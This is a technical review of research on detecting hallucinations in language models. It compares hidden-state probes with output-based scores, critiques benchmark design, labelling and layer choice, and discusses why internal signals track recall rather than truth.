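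The full test used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers for each question. The probe beat the best of three output scores in every combination of model and relation. The average relative gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 14% for Llama-3-8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

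A probe might learn facts from its own training data, so Gekhman and colleagues made sure that no subject or object appeared in both the training and test questions. The comparison still favours the probe, because it learned from answers marked right or wrong, while the three output scores had no training. A classifier trained on a combination of output signals might have narrowed the gap.

The probe was also of limited help in choosing answers:

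| Method of choosing among the samples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding, no choice | 21.2% |
| Highest generation probability | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Perfect choice | 44.3% |

When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates by hand, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. This result reflects recognition rather than recall, because the probe reads a hidden state computed after the researchers supplied the answer.

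Probes trained on hidden states are also more accurate than a model's replies about quantities. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found that models make mistakes when asked whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Yet a single linear projection of a hidden layer recovered the sizes of such numbers with a relative error of about 2.3% on restricted synthetic text. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) found that a linear regression on hidden states estimated statistics such as county unemployment and company assets more accurately than the models' written answers did. Training may again account for part of the advantage, since a regression can learn to correct systematic errors that the model makes when it writes a number.

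The gap looks larger still for questions that have no answer. The SelfAware dataset combines ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, such as predictions and matters of opinion. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe at layer 15 separated the two kinds with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of its accuracies on each kind). The model declined to answer 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones, so its refusals were almost unrelated to answerability. If the probe was equally accurate on both kinds, its output provided about 0.73 of the 0.89 bits needed to tell them apart, while the decision to refuse provided less than 0.001 bits.

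This doesn't prove that the model detects unanswerable questions but answers them anyway. The answerable questions came from existing quiz datasets and the others didn't, so the probe may have learned to tell them apart by style or subject. Also, the unanswerable questions that the model answered were, on average, slightly further toward the unanswerable end of the direction separating the two groups than those it didn't answer. If that direction controlled refusals, one would expect the opposite.

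### What hidden states add to the output

For a hallucination detector, it isn't enough that hidden states contain information about correctness. They have to contain something that the output doesn't already provide. Let C be whether the answer is correct, H the hidden state and S the output signals, such as token probabilities and agreement between samples. The relevant quantity is the conditional mutual information:

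I(C;H|S) = I(C;H,S) − I(C;S)

Measuring the output signals and the hidden state separately can't show how much information about correctness the hidden state adds. For example, if right and wrong answers are equally common, the output signals have 0.4 bits of information about correctness, and the hidden state has 0.5, then the two together have between 0.5 and 1 bit. So the hidden state could add between 0.1 and 0.6 bits to what the output signals provide.

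The exact quantity is again uninformative if S includes the complete next-token probabilities. These almost surely identify the prompt, which determines the hidden state, so the hidden state adds zero bits. Experimenters instead measure how much a particular classifier improves when it receives the hidden states as well as S.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested this on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness from its description, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a number that didn't exist. The other task was multiple choice. Their baseline detector combined five groups of features: the identity of the answer, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation and sampling. They trained a logistic regression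 on each group and another to combine the five scores. The full detector also used a score from a logistic regression on the hidden state at 70% of the model's depth.

| Model and task | AUROC, output baseline | AUROC, hidden state alone | AUROC, both | Gain | Share of the distance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
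| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 24% |

All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero. Used alone, the hidden state did best on the recall task. It also added least there, but the baseline was already close to 1, so little improvement was possible. The gains are much more alike as shares of the possible improvement.

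The recall result is probably weak evidence about other kinds of error. Predicting correctness from the answer's identity alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 with Qwen, and the same catalogue number could appear in both training and test data, so a detector could memorize which numbers were invented. A number that exists but belongs to a different technique counted as correct.

The multiple-choice gains depend on both the baseline and the classifier. Llama often explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues added the full explanation to the baseline, the gain from the hidden state dropped from 0.060 to 0.039. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, and its gain barely changed. But Qwen's gain fell from 0.029 to 0.0045, which was no longer distinguishable from zero, when a small neural network replaced logistic regression on the hidden state.

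Hidden states look better when compared with a weaker baseline. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (now listed as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used only 50 labelled questions. They subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, then scored new answers along the resulting direction. The AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the answer's log-probability. Log-probability is only one output signal, so the result doesn't show what the direction would add to several.

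Features of the prompt alone can predict correctness about as well as a probe on the hidden state. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a probe was 2.4 percentage points better than the best prompt-based baseline across all questions and 2.5 points worse on one group of obscure questions, with both differences within the noise. The paper plausibly suggests that the model need not represent correctness at all, because correctness also depends on the world. Some internal state does have to encode whether to refuse or make something up, since the model itself determines that.

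Hidden states have a clearer advantage before there is much output to examine. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. For 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer after 48 tokens, surface features of the text so far predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.52. Adding the hidden states raised it to 0.76. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the size of the gain is uncertain (95% interval 0.13 to 0.37), and the hidden states didn't beat every method of reading the visible text. Still, a warning at this stage could stop a wrong answer before the model has written it.

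### Absent and inaccessible knowledge

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it but failed to retrieve it. A low score from a hidden-state detector doesn't distinguish these cases, but researchers can investigate the difference through the model's behaviour.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but the strongest models failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning first.

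The definitions exaggerate the gap between encoded and known facts. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each task or question, independently of the others. It would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%, even though none of the tasks or questions was harder than any other. Real results aren't independent, so the effect is probably smaller.

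Other findings are harder to explain this way. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones, but most models did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they could choose from a list. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may often bring out knowledge that seems hidden in a model's internal states.

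*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a looser test that counts knowledge as accessible if at least one rewording of the question produces the correct answer. Among questions with unstable answers, the median share of successful rewordings was 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. Some of these successes could be luck, because a model that guesses correctly 5% of the time has a 79% chance of at least one success in 30 independent attempts.

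In a stricter test, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (*Knowing Without Naming*, 2026) gave six models definitions and asked for the word that matched each one. They looked at words that a model failed to produce in 21 attempts. For example, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" every time it was asked for the word for the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently. When told that the word begins with "u", it gave the correct word, "unilateralism", in all 20 attempts.

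Giving the correct first letter as a hint corrected 62% of the failures on English words, compared with 11% for another 20 attempts without a hint and 5% for a wrong letter. In Chinese, giving the first character raised the share corrected from 4.5% to 34%. A single letter can't teach a model a word it has never learned, so the knowledge was not simply absent.

However, the hint supplies information, and the model may use it to search for the word rather than retrieve it. A word that the model fails to produce in 21 attempts could still have a probability of several percent per attempt. Suppose "unilateralism" has a probability of 1%, and all words beginning with "u" have 1.25% between them. Ruling out the other letters would raise its probability to 80%. In that case, the word was in the output probabilities all along, and the hidden state need not contain anything more. Xia and colleagues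 accept that their controls can't fully separate retrieval from such a search. The method also fails outside vocabulary, where the same kind of hint recovered only 2% of 300 facts.

They also tested whether anything could predict a failure to name the word. The model's own confidence rating was no better than chance. A probe on the hidden states did better, but not as well as the entropy of the sampled answers or the probability the model assigned to its answer being correct. None of these signals reliably distinguished words the model would recognize from words it wouldn't. The other five models' average failure rate on the same word predicted failure better than any of the probes, so the probes may mostly detect that a word is hard for language models in general.

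## Do the reported detection results survive controlled tests?

Most detection results so far come from the researchers who proposed the detector. Other groups have since compared many detectors on shared data or looked for flaws in the datasets and labels. Trained probes do best in most of these comparisons, though often only on data that resembles their training data. Methods that need no labels do worse on average, but the size of the gap varies between studies.

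### Supplied answers

A test can use answers generated by the tested model or answers supplied by the dataset. HaluEval, for example, supplies wrong answers that ChatGPT made up on request. These may differ from the right answers in wording or length, and a classifier can learn that difference without learning anything about what the tested model knows.

*PARALLAX* compares 22 detection methods on six datasets. It measures this problem with a baseline, TxtEmb, that has no access to the model. TxtEmb counts the words in each text, gives rare words more weight, and computes a cosine similarity. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions.

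The 0.98 is hard to interpret. In the published formula, TxtEmb compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer, which gives only one number per question and so can't rank the right answer above the wrong one. If the code instead compares each answer with the reference, the baseline uses the correct answer, which a detector never has. A classifier trained only on the words of the answers would be a fairer control.

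A second experiment in the same paper is more convincing. A trained probe had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval with supplied answers, but only 0.62 when the model generated its own.

Supplied answers can also make a detector look worse than it is. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a right and a wrong answer to each question. Linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, while EigenScore and agreement between sampled answers never exceeded 0.54. Those two methods are computed from new answers sampled from the model, not from the supplied one. A right and a wrong answer to the same question therefore get the same score, apart from sampling noise, and the AUROC has to be close to 0.5. Aiersilan attributes the low scores to this test design. The layer-wise score of Kim and colleagues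 would fail in the same way, since it doesn't use the answer either.

### HaluBench and RAGTruth

*PARALLAX* treats two of its six datasets as free of this problem: HaluBench, which covers questions from several domains, and RAGTruth, in which people marked hallucinations in answers based on supplied documents. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | What it uses | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
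|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Trained probe on one layer | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | Trained probe on differences between layers | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| MIND | Hidden states, without human labels | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| HaloScope | Hidden states, without human labels | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| DoLa | Contrast between early and late predictions | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| EigenScore | Spread of hidden states over sampled answers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
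| HalluShift | Cosine distance between two layers | 0.31 | 0.52 |

The paper concludes that label-free methods are near chance on both datasets, that only the two supervised probes are reliable on HaluBench, and that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. Its tables don't fully support this. A score of 0.67 is weak but above chance. HalluShift's 0.31 would become 0.69 if reversed, which means that hallucinated answers tended to change less between the two layers than sound ones. Another trained probe, which compares the hidden states before and after the answer, reached 0.97 on HaluBench. On RAGTruth, a probe on the variation between sampled answers scored 0.78 and a method called PRISM scored 0.39, both outside the stated range.

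The HaluBench answers also may not have been freely generated. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes HaluBench as a dataset of wrong answers produced by a language model, much like HaluEval. *PARALLAX* lists exactly 250 hallucinated and 250 non-hallucinated answers for it, but twelve models writing their own answers would each make a different number of mistakes. TxtEmb scored 0.77 on the dataset, although the paper's overview gives about 0.50. The 0.91 may therefore partly reflect the wording of the answers.

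The RAGTruth result has a different weakness. Most of the datasets had 500 items, and the researchers set aside a fifth of each for testing. With about 100 test answers, random guessing will give an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of tests. Scores between 0.43 and 0.57 are consistent with guessing, but a detector with a true AUROC of 0.6 could easily score in that range too.

*PARALLAX* tested all 22 methods on only one model and four of them on the other eleven. The researchers reduced the models' weights to 4 bits and reimplemented several detectors, including SAPLMA and MIND. The reduced precision can't be the main reason for the low scores, because Aiersilan also used 4-bit models and got much higher scores. Differences in implementation may matter more. On HaluEval with supplied answers, SAPLMA scored 0.54 in *PARALLAX*, while Aiersilan's version of the same kind of probe scored at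 least 0.997 on all three models.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports less pessimistic results. It tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using answers generated by four Llama and Qwen models and labelled by GPT-4o-mini. On RAGTruth, AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.78 for SAPLMA and from 0.63 to 0.84 for MIND, depending on the model. MIND, which uses no human labels, also averaged 0.75 to 0.78 on question answering, so methods without human labels don't always fail.

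In the same comparison, Li and colleagues found that the ICR Probe averaged 0.58 to 0.61 on question answering, 14 to 20 points below SAPLMA, which it had mostly beaten in Zhang and colleagues' own tests. The models and most of the datasets differ, so this isn't an exact replication, but the gap is large.

Even the better detectors' performance depended heavily on the task. With Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA scored 0.93 when the model had to call software tools and 0.67 on summaries. The weakest scores in this benchmark are probably too high. The main table contains more than 500 AUROCs, and many are close to 0.5 but none is below it. If the researchers had fixed the direction of every score in advance, some should have fallen below 0.5.

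### The mix of tasks in RAGTruth

A detector may get a good overall score on RAGTruth by recognizing the task rather than the hallucination. The dataset combines question answering, summarization and turning structured data into text, and hallucinations are much more common in the last task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a detector can score by using only this difference between tasks.

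Their baseline flags every data-to-text answer and no others. The published results for Llama-2-7B imply that 123 of the 150 data-to-text answers in the test set contained a hallucination, compared with 52 of 150 for question answering and 51 of 150 for summaries. The baseline therefore flags 123 of 226 hallucinated answers (54%) and 27 of 224 sound ones (12%). Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

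(1 + 0.54 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.71

SAPLMA scored 0.70 on the same data, and two versions of ReDeEP scored 0.73 and 0.75. ReDeEP combines attention to the source text with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between readings before and after a layer's feed-forward part. On individual tasks, its token-based version scored only 0.64 for question answering, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for data-to-text.

A detector that reads hidden states can easily learn to tell which task a prompt belongs to. The data-to-text prompts use JSON, a format for structured data, and a linear probe on the last token's final hidden state recognized them perfectly. Li and colleagues report one score for RAGTruth as a whole, so task recognition may have raised it.

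### Transfer to new data

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD. ReDeEP scored 0.52, logistic regression on hidden states 0.51 and SAPLMA 0.55. ReDeEP has settings to tune, even though it isn't a trained classifier. It scored 0.62 on Dolly, another dataset of answers based on documents, when tuned on Dolly and 0.50 when tuned on RAGTruth.

The DRIFT probe in *PARALLAX* transferred just as badly. It scored 0.73 when trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench, but between 0.31 and 0.60 for every other pair of different datasets. The higher score is consistent with the suspicion that both datasets contain wrong answers made up by a language model.

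Other results are much better. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT* (a different method with the same name), trained a small network on hidden states from layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B. They used four datasets of questions without a supporting passage and had GPT-4o label Qwen's own answers. When they trained the network on one dataset and tested it on another, the AUROC was mostly between 0.75 and 0.93 with hidden states from both question and answer, and mostly between 0.72 and 0.88 with those from the question alone.

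These studies don't necessarily conflict. All four of Bhatnagar and colleagues' datasets test what a model remembers, while moving from RAGTruth to SQuAD changes both the task and the typical kind of error. A probe that has learned to recognize obscure questions could do well on several quiz datasets and be useless for checking a summary. The high scores from the question alone suggest that the probes partly detect obscure questions, because the model has not yet written anything that could be false.

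### Differences between layers

HalluShift and the divergence maps of Badash and colleagues rely on the idea that change between layers is informative in itself. *PARALLAX* directly tests the simplest form of this idea.

Its DRIFT probe averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at four layers, between 60% and 85% of the model's depth. For each of the six pairs of layers, it computes the difference between the two vectors, the length of that difference, and the cosine similarity. Hidden states in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 coordinates, so this gives 6 × 8,194, or 49,164 numbers, which go into a logistic regression. The ablation replaces them with the averaged hidden states of three of the layers, placed end to end. These are the mean AUROCs over twelve models:

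| Input to the classifier | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between four layers | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| Three layers end to end | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| Last token at one layer (SAPLMA) | 0.706 | 0.879 |

On TruthfulQA, the plain hidden states did better than the differences for all twelve models. On HaluBench, the two were practically tied.

This is partly because a linear classifier that receives the original values can subtract them itself, so giving it only the differences mostly removes information. Suppose a coordinate goes from 3 to 5 between two layers for one answer, and from 13 to 15 for another. The difference is 2 both times, so a classifier that receives only the difference can't tell the answers apart, while one that receives the original values can. The cosine similarities and lengths do add information for a linear classifier, but they make up only 12 of the 49,164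 numbers.

The result may not hold for the divergence maps, because their classifier uses decision trees. A tree that splits on one number at a time can't easily reconstruct a divergence from thousands of coordinates. Nobody appears to have published the same ablation for the maps.

### What geometric scores respond to

Yeats and colleagues tested which faults in an answer change matrix entropy, which measures the spread of hidden states, and two other scores. They wrote questions with numerical answers about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word occurs in a list. A correct response was, for example, "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They then introduced one fault at a time and ran the result through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

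Besides matrix entropy, they tested the hidden score, which measures the volume spanned by the tokens' hidden states, and the attention score, which measures how much tokens attend to themselves. The table shows the AUROCs for the most severe version of each fault, with all three subjects mixed together.

| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
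| Hedging word such as "maybe" | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Response to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Response repeated with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Response cut off early | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

None of the measures was good at detecting a wrong number, the only factual error in the table. They responded much more strongly to irrelevance, and to incoherence or incompleteness, though sometimes in the wrong direction.

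Length probably explains part of this pattern. The entropy of m tokens can't exceed log₂ m bits, so the limit is 3.8 bits for 14 tokens and 5.8 bits for 56. Repeating a response makes it longer and can raise its entropy, while cutting it off does the opposite. A perfect score for incoherence may therefore be weak evidence that the method can detect contradictions in a text of normal length.

Matrix entropy did detect wrong numbers in multiplication, with an AUROC of 0.92. The AUROC was 0.56 for history, 0.53 for counting, and 0.56 for all three together. Mixing subjects can lower the AUROC even of a score that works perfectly within each subject. Suppose right answers score 2.0 and wrong answers 2.2 in multiplication, 3.0 and 3.2 in history, and 4.0 and 4.2 in counting. The AUROC is 1 within each subject. When the subjects are mixed, it falls to 0.67, because only six of the nine pairs of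 a wrong and a right answer are in the correct order. For example, wrong multiplication answers score below right history answers.

Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each response with altered copies of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the stated number, computed the score f for each copy, and used

f* = (f − mean over the copies) / (standard deviation over the copies)

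The copies are about the same subject and have almost the same length, so the effects of subject and length largely cancel. For matrix entropy, the AUROC on all subjects together rose from 0.55 to 0.96, even for the smallest errors.

This is a striking improvement, but it requires someone to locate the answer within the response and know how to alter it, and the model has to read six more versions. That is easy for an answer like 2,438 and much harder for an explanation or a summary. A fair test would also include the simpler method of comparing the probability the model gives 2,438 with the probabilities it gives neighbouring numbers. Yeats and colleagues used only one model, and they report each AUROC from the best-performing layer, which makes weak scores look better than they are.

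### The choice of layer

That best layer varies by task. In most of Yeats and colleagues' tests of wrong numbers in multiplication, it was one of the last two of 32 layers, while for the larger errors in history it was layer 16. Aiersilan's linear probes did best in layers 13 to 18 of Llama and Mistral on ordinary text, and in layers 19 to 20 of Qwen's 28. In *PARALLAX*, the best single layer for HaluBench was at 85% of the model's depth.

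In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that finds a good layer without trying every layer on the test data. They trained a small neural network on each layer's hidden states and compared several rules for choosing a layer.

One rule picks the layer with the highest effective rank. Effective rank is the exponential of an entropy computed from the singular values of the hidden states, so it is closely related to matrix entropy. Another rule picks the layer where the network has the lowest loss on validation data. Others use gradients, or how sharply the path of hidden states turns from token to token.

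Their own rule uses intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the hidden states vary. To estimate it, they divide each state's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. Half of these ratios exceed 2 in one dimension, but in ten dimensions half exceed only 1.07, because the two nearest neighbours are usually almost equally far away. Across the layers, intrinsic dimension tends to peak once in the middle and again near the output. The highest peak is often at a late layer that is poor for detection, so they pick the first peak that isn't followed by a steady rise over the next seven layers.

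| Rule | Questions, Llama | Questions, Mistral | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest effective rank | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| First peak of intrinsic dimension | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |

Choosing the layer at the first peak gave the highest average in every column, but for question answering its advantage over choosing by validation loss was negligible with Llama and small with Mistral. Validation loss requires labels, but so does training the network that reads the chosen layer. The first-peak rule is more clearly useful for summaries.

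The choice of token also affects the results. Llama often kept writing after it had answered, up to the 30-token limit, and sometimes contradicted itself. When Wang and colleagues cut every answer after its first sentence, all the detectors they tested improved on average, including those that use only the output. Detectors should therefore be compared using the same stopping rule.

### Labels and answer length

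A detector can also gain or lose because of how experimenters decide which answers are wrong. Many papers rely on ROUGE, the word-overlap measure. *The Illusion of Progress* relabelled answers with GPT-4o-mini and recomputed the AUROCs. The effect was largest for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions:

| Detector | ROUGE labels | Language-model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| EigenScore | 0.87 | 0.67 |
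| Effective rank | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The paper gives the fall in perplexity's AUROC as 45.9%, but that is relative to the lower value. The fall is 31% of the original AUROC. With Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy hardly changed on average, while EigenScore fell from 0.76 to 0.69.

Answer length accounts for much of the problem. EigenScore correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and ROUGE penalizes long answers. Repeating sentences four times in Mistral's answers raised an AUROC under ROUGE labels from 0.85 to 0.96 on Natural Questions, though it added no new claims. Better labels reduce the advantage from length but don't remove it. With language-model labels and five example answers in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.75 and 0.69 for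 EigenScore. HIDE should also be compared with a length baseline, because its published scores closely follow answer length.

Language models are not necessarily good judges. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from seven models with human labels for 900 answers. The paper measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two people who labelled the same 300 answers had a kappa of 0.81.

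GPT-5.4's agreement with the human annotator depended heavily on its instructions. An answer can be true but include details missing from the reference, as when the reference is "Olympia" and the model writes "Olympia, which lies on Puget Sound". When the prompt asked whether the reference supported the answer, GPT-5.4 had a kappa of only 0.02 to 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers, and it flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral answers that the human annotator had accepted. When the prompt asked about factual correctness instead, kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.78. Claude Opus 4.7 was less sensitive to the change, with values of 0.69 to 0.74 under the first prompt and 0.71 to 0.76 under the second.

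ROUGE reached only 0.40 to 0.48, even with the best threshold for each model. Those thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5. A strong judge with the wrong instructions can reproduce the bias against longer answers that people dropped ROUGE to avoid.

### Detectors without an independent test

The studies cover only part of the family of detectors that compare layers or hidden states.

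| Detector | Independent tests |
|---|---|
| SAPLMA and similar probes | *PARALLAX*, Li and colleagues, Dubanowska and colleagues, Aiersilan |
| EigenScore | *PARALLAX*, Li and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Aiersilan, *The Illusion of Progress* |
| Matrix entropy | Yeats and colleagues |
| ICR Probe | Li and colleagues |
| ReDeEP | Dubanowska and colleagues |
| DoLa's contrast, used as a detector | *PARALLAX* |
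| Layer-wise usable information, HIDE, divergence maps, Information Emergence, D2HScore | None in these studies |

The failure of one method in the table isn't evidence against another. For example, HalluShift's cosine distance and the divergence-map method both compare layers, but the cosine distance is a single number, while the divergence-map method uses a trained classifier with about a thousand inputs. DoLa's poor scores as a detector also don't show that it fails at choosing tokens.

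### A minimal test

These studies suggest five requirements for testing any of the detectors, including those that nobody has checked independently:

1. **Generated answers.** The model under test should write its own answers, with the same stopping rule for every detector. Experimenters should report refusals separately.

2. **Checked labels.** People or a strong language model should judge the answers. The instructions should state whether the question is factual correctness or support from a source, and people should check a sample of any automatic labels.

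3. **Simple baselines.** The comparison should include the number of tokens in the answer, a classifier trained only on the words of the question and answer, and the answer's probability. Experimenters should also measure what the detector adds to all of them combined.

4. **Mixed domains.** Experimenters should report results for each task and for all tasks together, alongside a baseline that knows only the task. At least one test dataset should play no part in training or tuning.

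5. **A fixed layer.** Experimenters should choose the layer, the direction of the score and all other settings before they look at the test answers. They also need enough of those answers. With 1,000, half of them hallucinated, a detector that guesses will score between 0.46 and 0.54 in 95% of tests.

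## Can these measures tell true answers from false ones?

A detector can rank right answers above wrong ones by measuring something that usually accompanies truth, rather than truth itself. For hidden states, this is most likely recall, meaning that the model draws on something it has learned about the subject instead of making up an answer from little information. Recall doesn't indicate truth when what the model has learned is false.

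### Two worlds with the same training text

Suppose every biography of an inventor, Ada Marsh, says she was born in Leeds. That could be true, or she could have been born in York and every later writer could have copied a clerk's mistake. The text would be exactly the same in either case.

Suppose Marsh was born in Leeds in one world and somewhere else in another, but the training data are the same in both. If the same model is trained in each world, starting from the same random weights and using the data in the same order, the trained weights are also identical. When someone asks where Marsh was born, the model computes the same hidden states and answers "Leeds" both times. The dependence between prompt and answer, the divergences between layers, the output probabilities and the reading of any given probe are also the same, even though the answer is true only in the first world. If the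 two worlds are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether "Leeds" is true, and knowing the hidden states removes none of it.

This holds for every score computed from the model, so a better estimator or a different layer wouldn't help. Only outside evidence, such as a letter in a York archive, would help. People who label a model's answers can bring in such evidence. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, in its theoretical setting, reliable detection becomes achievable when the detector learns from labelled incorrect examples as well as correct ones. But labels on other questions won't reveal this clerk's mistake.

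At best, the hidden states could show whether the model is honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a system honest if it accurately reports its beliefs, and distinguishes this from truthfulness. If the model in our example has beliefs at all, its answer is honest in both worlds.

### Recall as a stand-in for truth

Such mistakes may be rare. If most of what the training text repeats is true, a measure of recall will predict truth well.

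Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, recalling 600 answers and inventing 400. If 95% of the recalled answers and 10% of the invented ones are true, there are 610 true answers and 390 false ones. A detector that perfectly identifies invented answers flags 360 of the false answers (92%) and 40 of the true ones (7%), which gives an AUROC of 0.93. If the training text is less reliable for another set of questions, so that only 60% of the recalled answers are true, the same detector's AUROC falls to 0.75, although it still identifies every invented answer. Among the recalled answers alone, the AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, because the detector gives them all the same score.

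How well a measure of recall separates true answers from false ones depends on the questions, especially on how many errors the model recalls rather than invents.

### Hallucinations built on learned associations

In October 2025, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, split hallucinations along these lines. A model might answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together in its training text. They call this an associated hallucination. If the model has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston and names Portland as the birthplace, the hallucination is unassociated. (Their own example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago. Obama taught there but studied elsewhere, so the association can mislead people too.)

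They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts to complete, each about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked later tokens from attending to the person's name and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the output distributions with and without the block. A large divergence means the answer depended heavily on the name. They classified a hallucination as associated if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

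Earlier work had found that a model recalling a fact builds up a description of the subject in its early layers, moves it to the last token in the middle layers, and extracts the answer near the top. To trace this process, the researchers corrupted the hidden states of the name's tokens or of the last token at one layer at a time, and blocked attention between them in windows of five layers. All three interventions affected correct answers and associated hallucinations to a similar degree, and unassociated hallucinations much less. At layer 25, the last token's hidden states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 between two correct answers, and about the same between two associated hallucinations. Between two unassociated hallucinations it was about 0.5, apparently because little information about the person had reached the last token and the shared wording of the prompts dominated.

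For unassociated hallucinations, this fits the hypothesis that information flows weakly when a model lacks knowledge. For associated ones it doesn't, since the information flows as strongly as it does for a correct answer. Detectors do much worse on them as well. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA when the test set contains correct answers and one kind of hallucination:

| Detector | Associated | Unassociated |
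|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral showed the same gap, with scores of 0.63 and 0.92 for the last token. Agreement between five sampled answers, tested separately, reached about 0.62 and 0.84 on both models. The attention probe comes closest to literally measuring information flow, and its performance dropped more than that of the other two probes. An AUROC of 0.69 is above chance, so the last token's state contains some information that helps separate associated hallucinations from correct answers, but not enough for a useful warning.

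Some of the contrast comes from how the wrong answers are sorted. Sorting them by how much they depend on the name groups together those that resemble correct answers, and detectors that use related signals will struggle with that group. Cheang and colleagues accept this for the attention results, but point out that their interventions on hidden states showed the same pattern.

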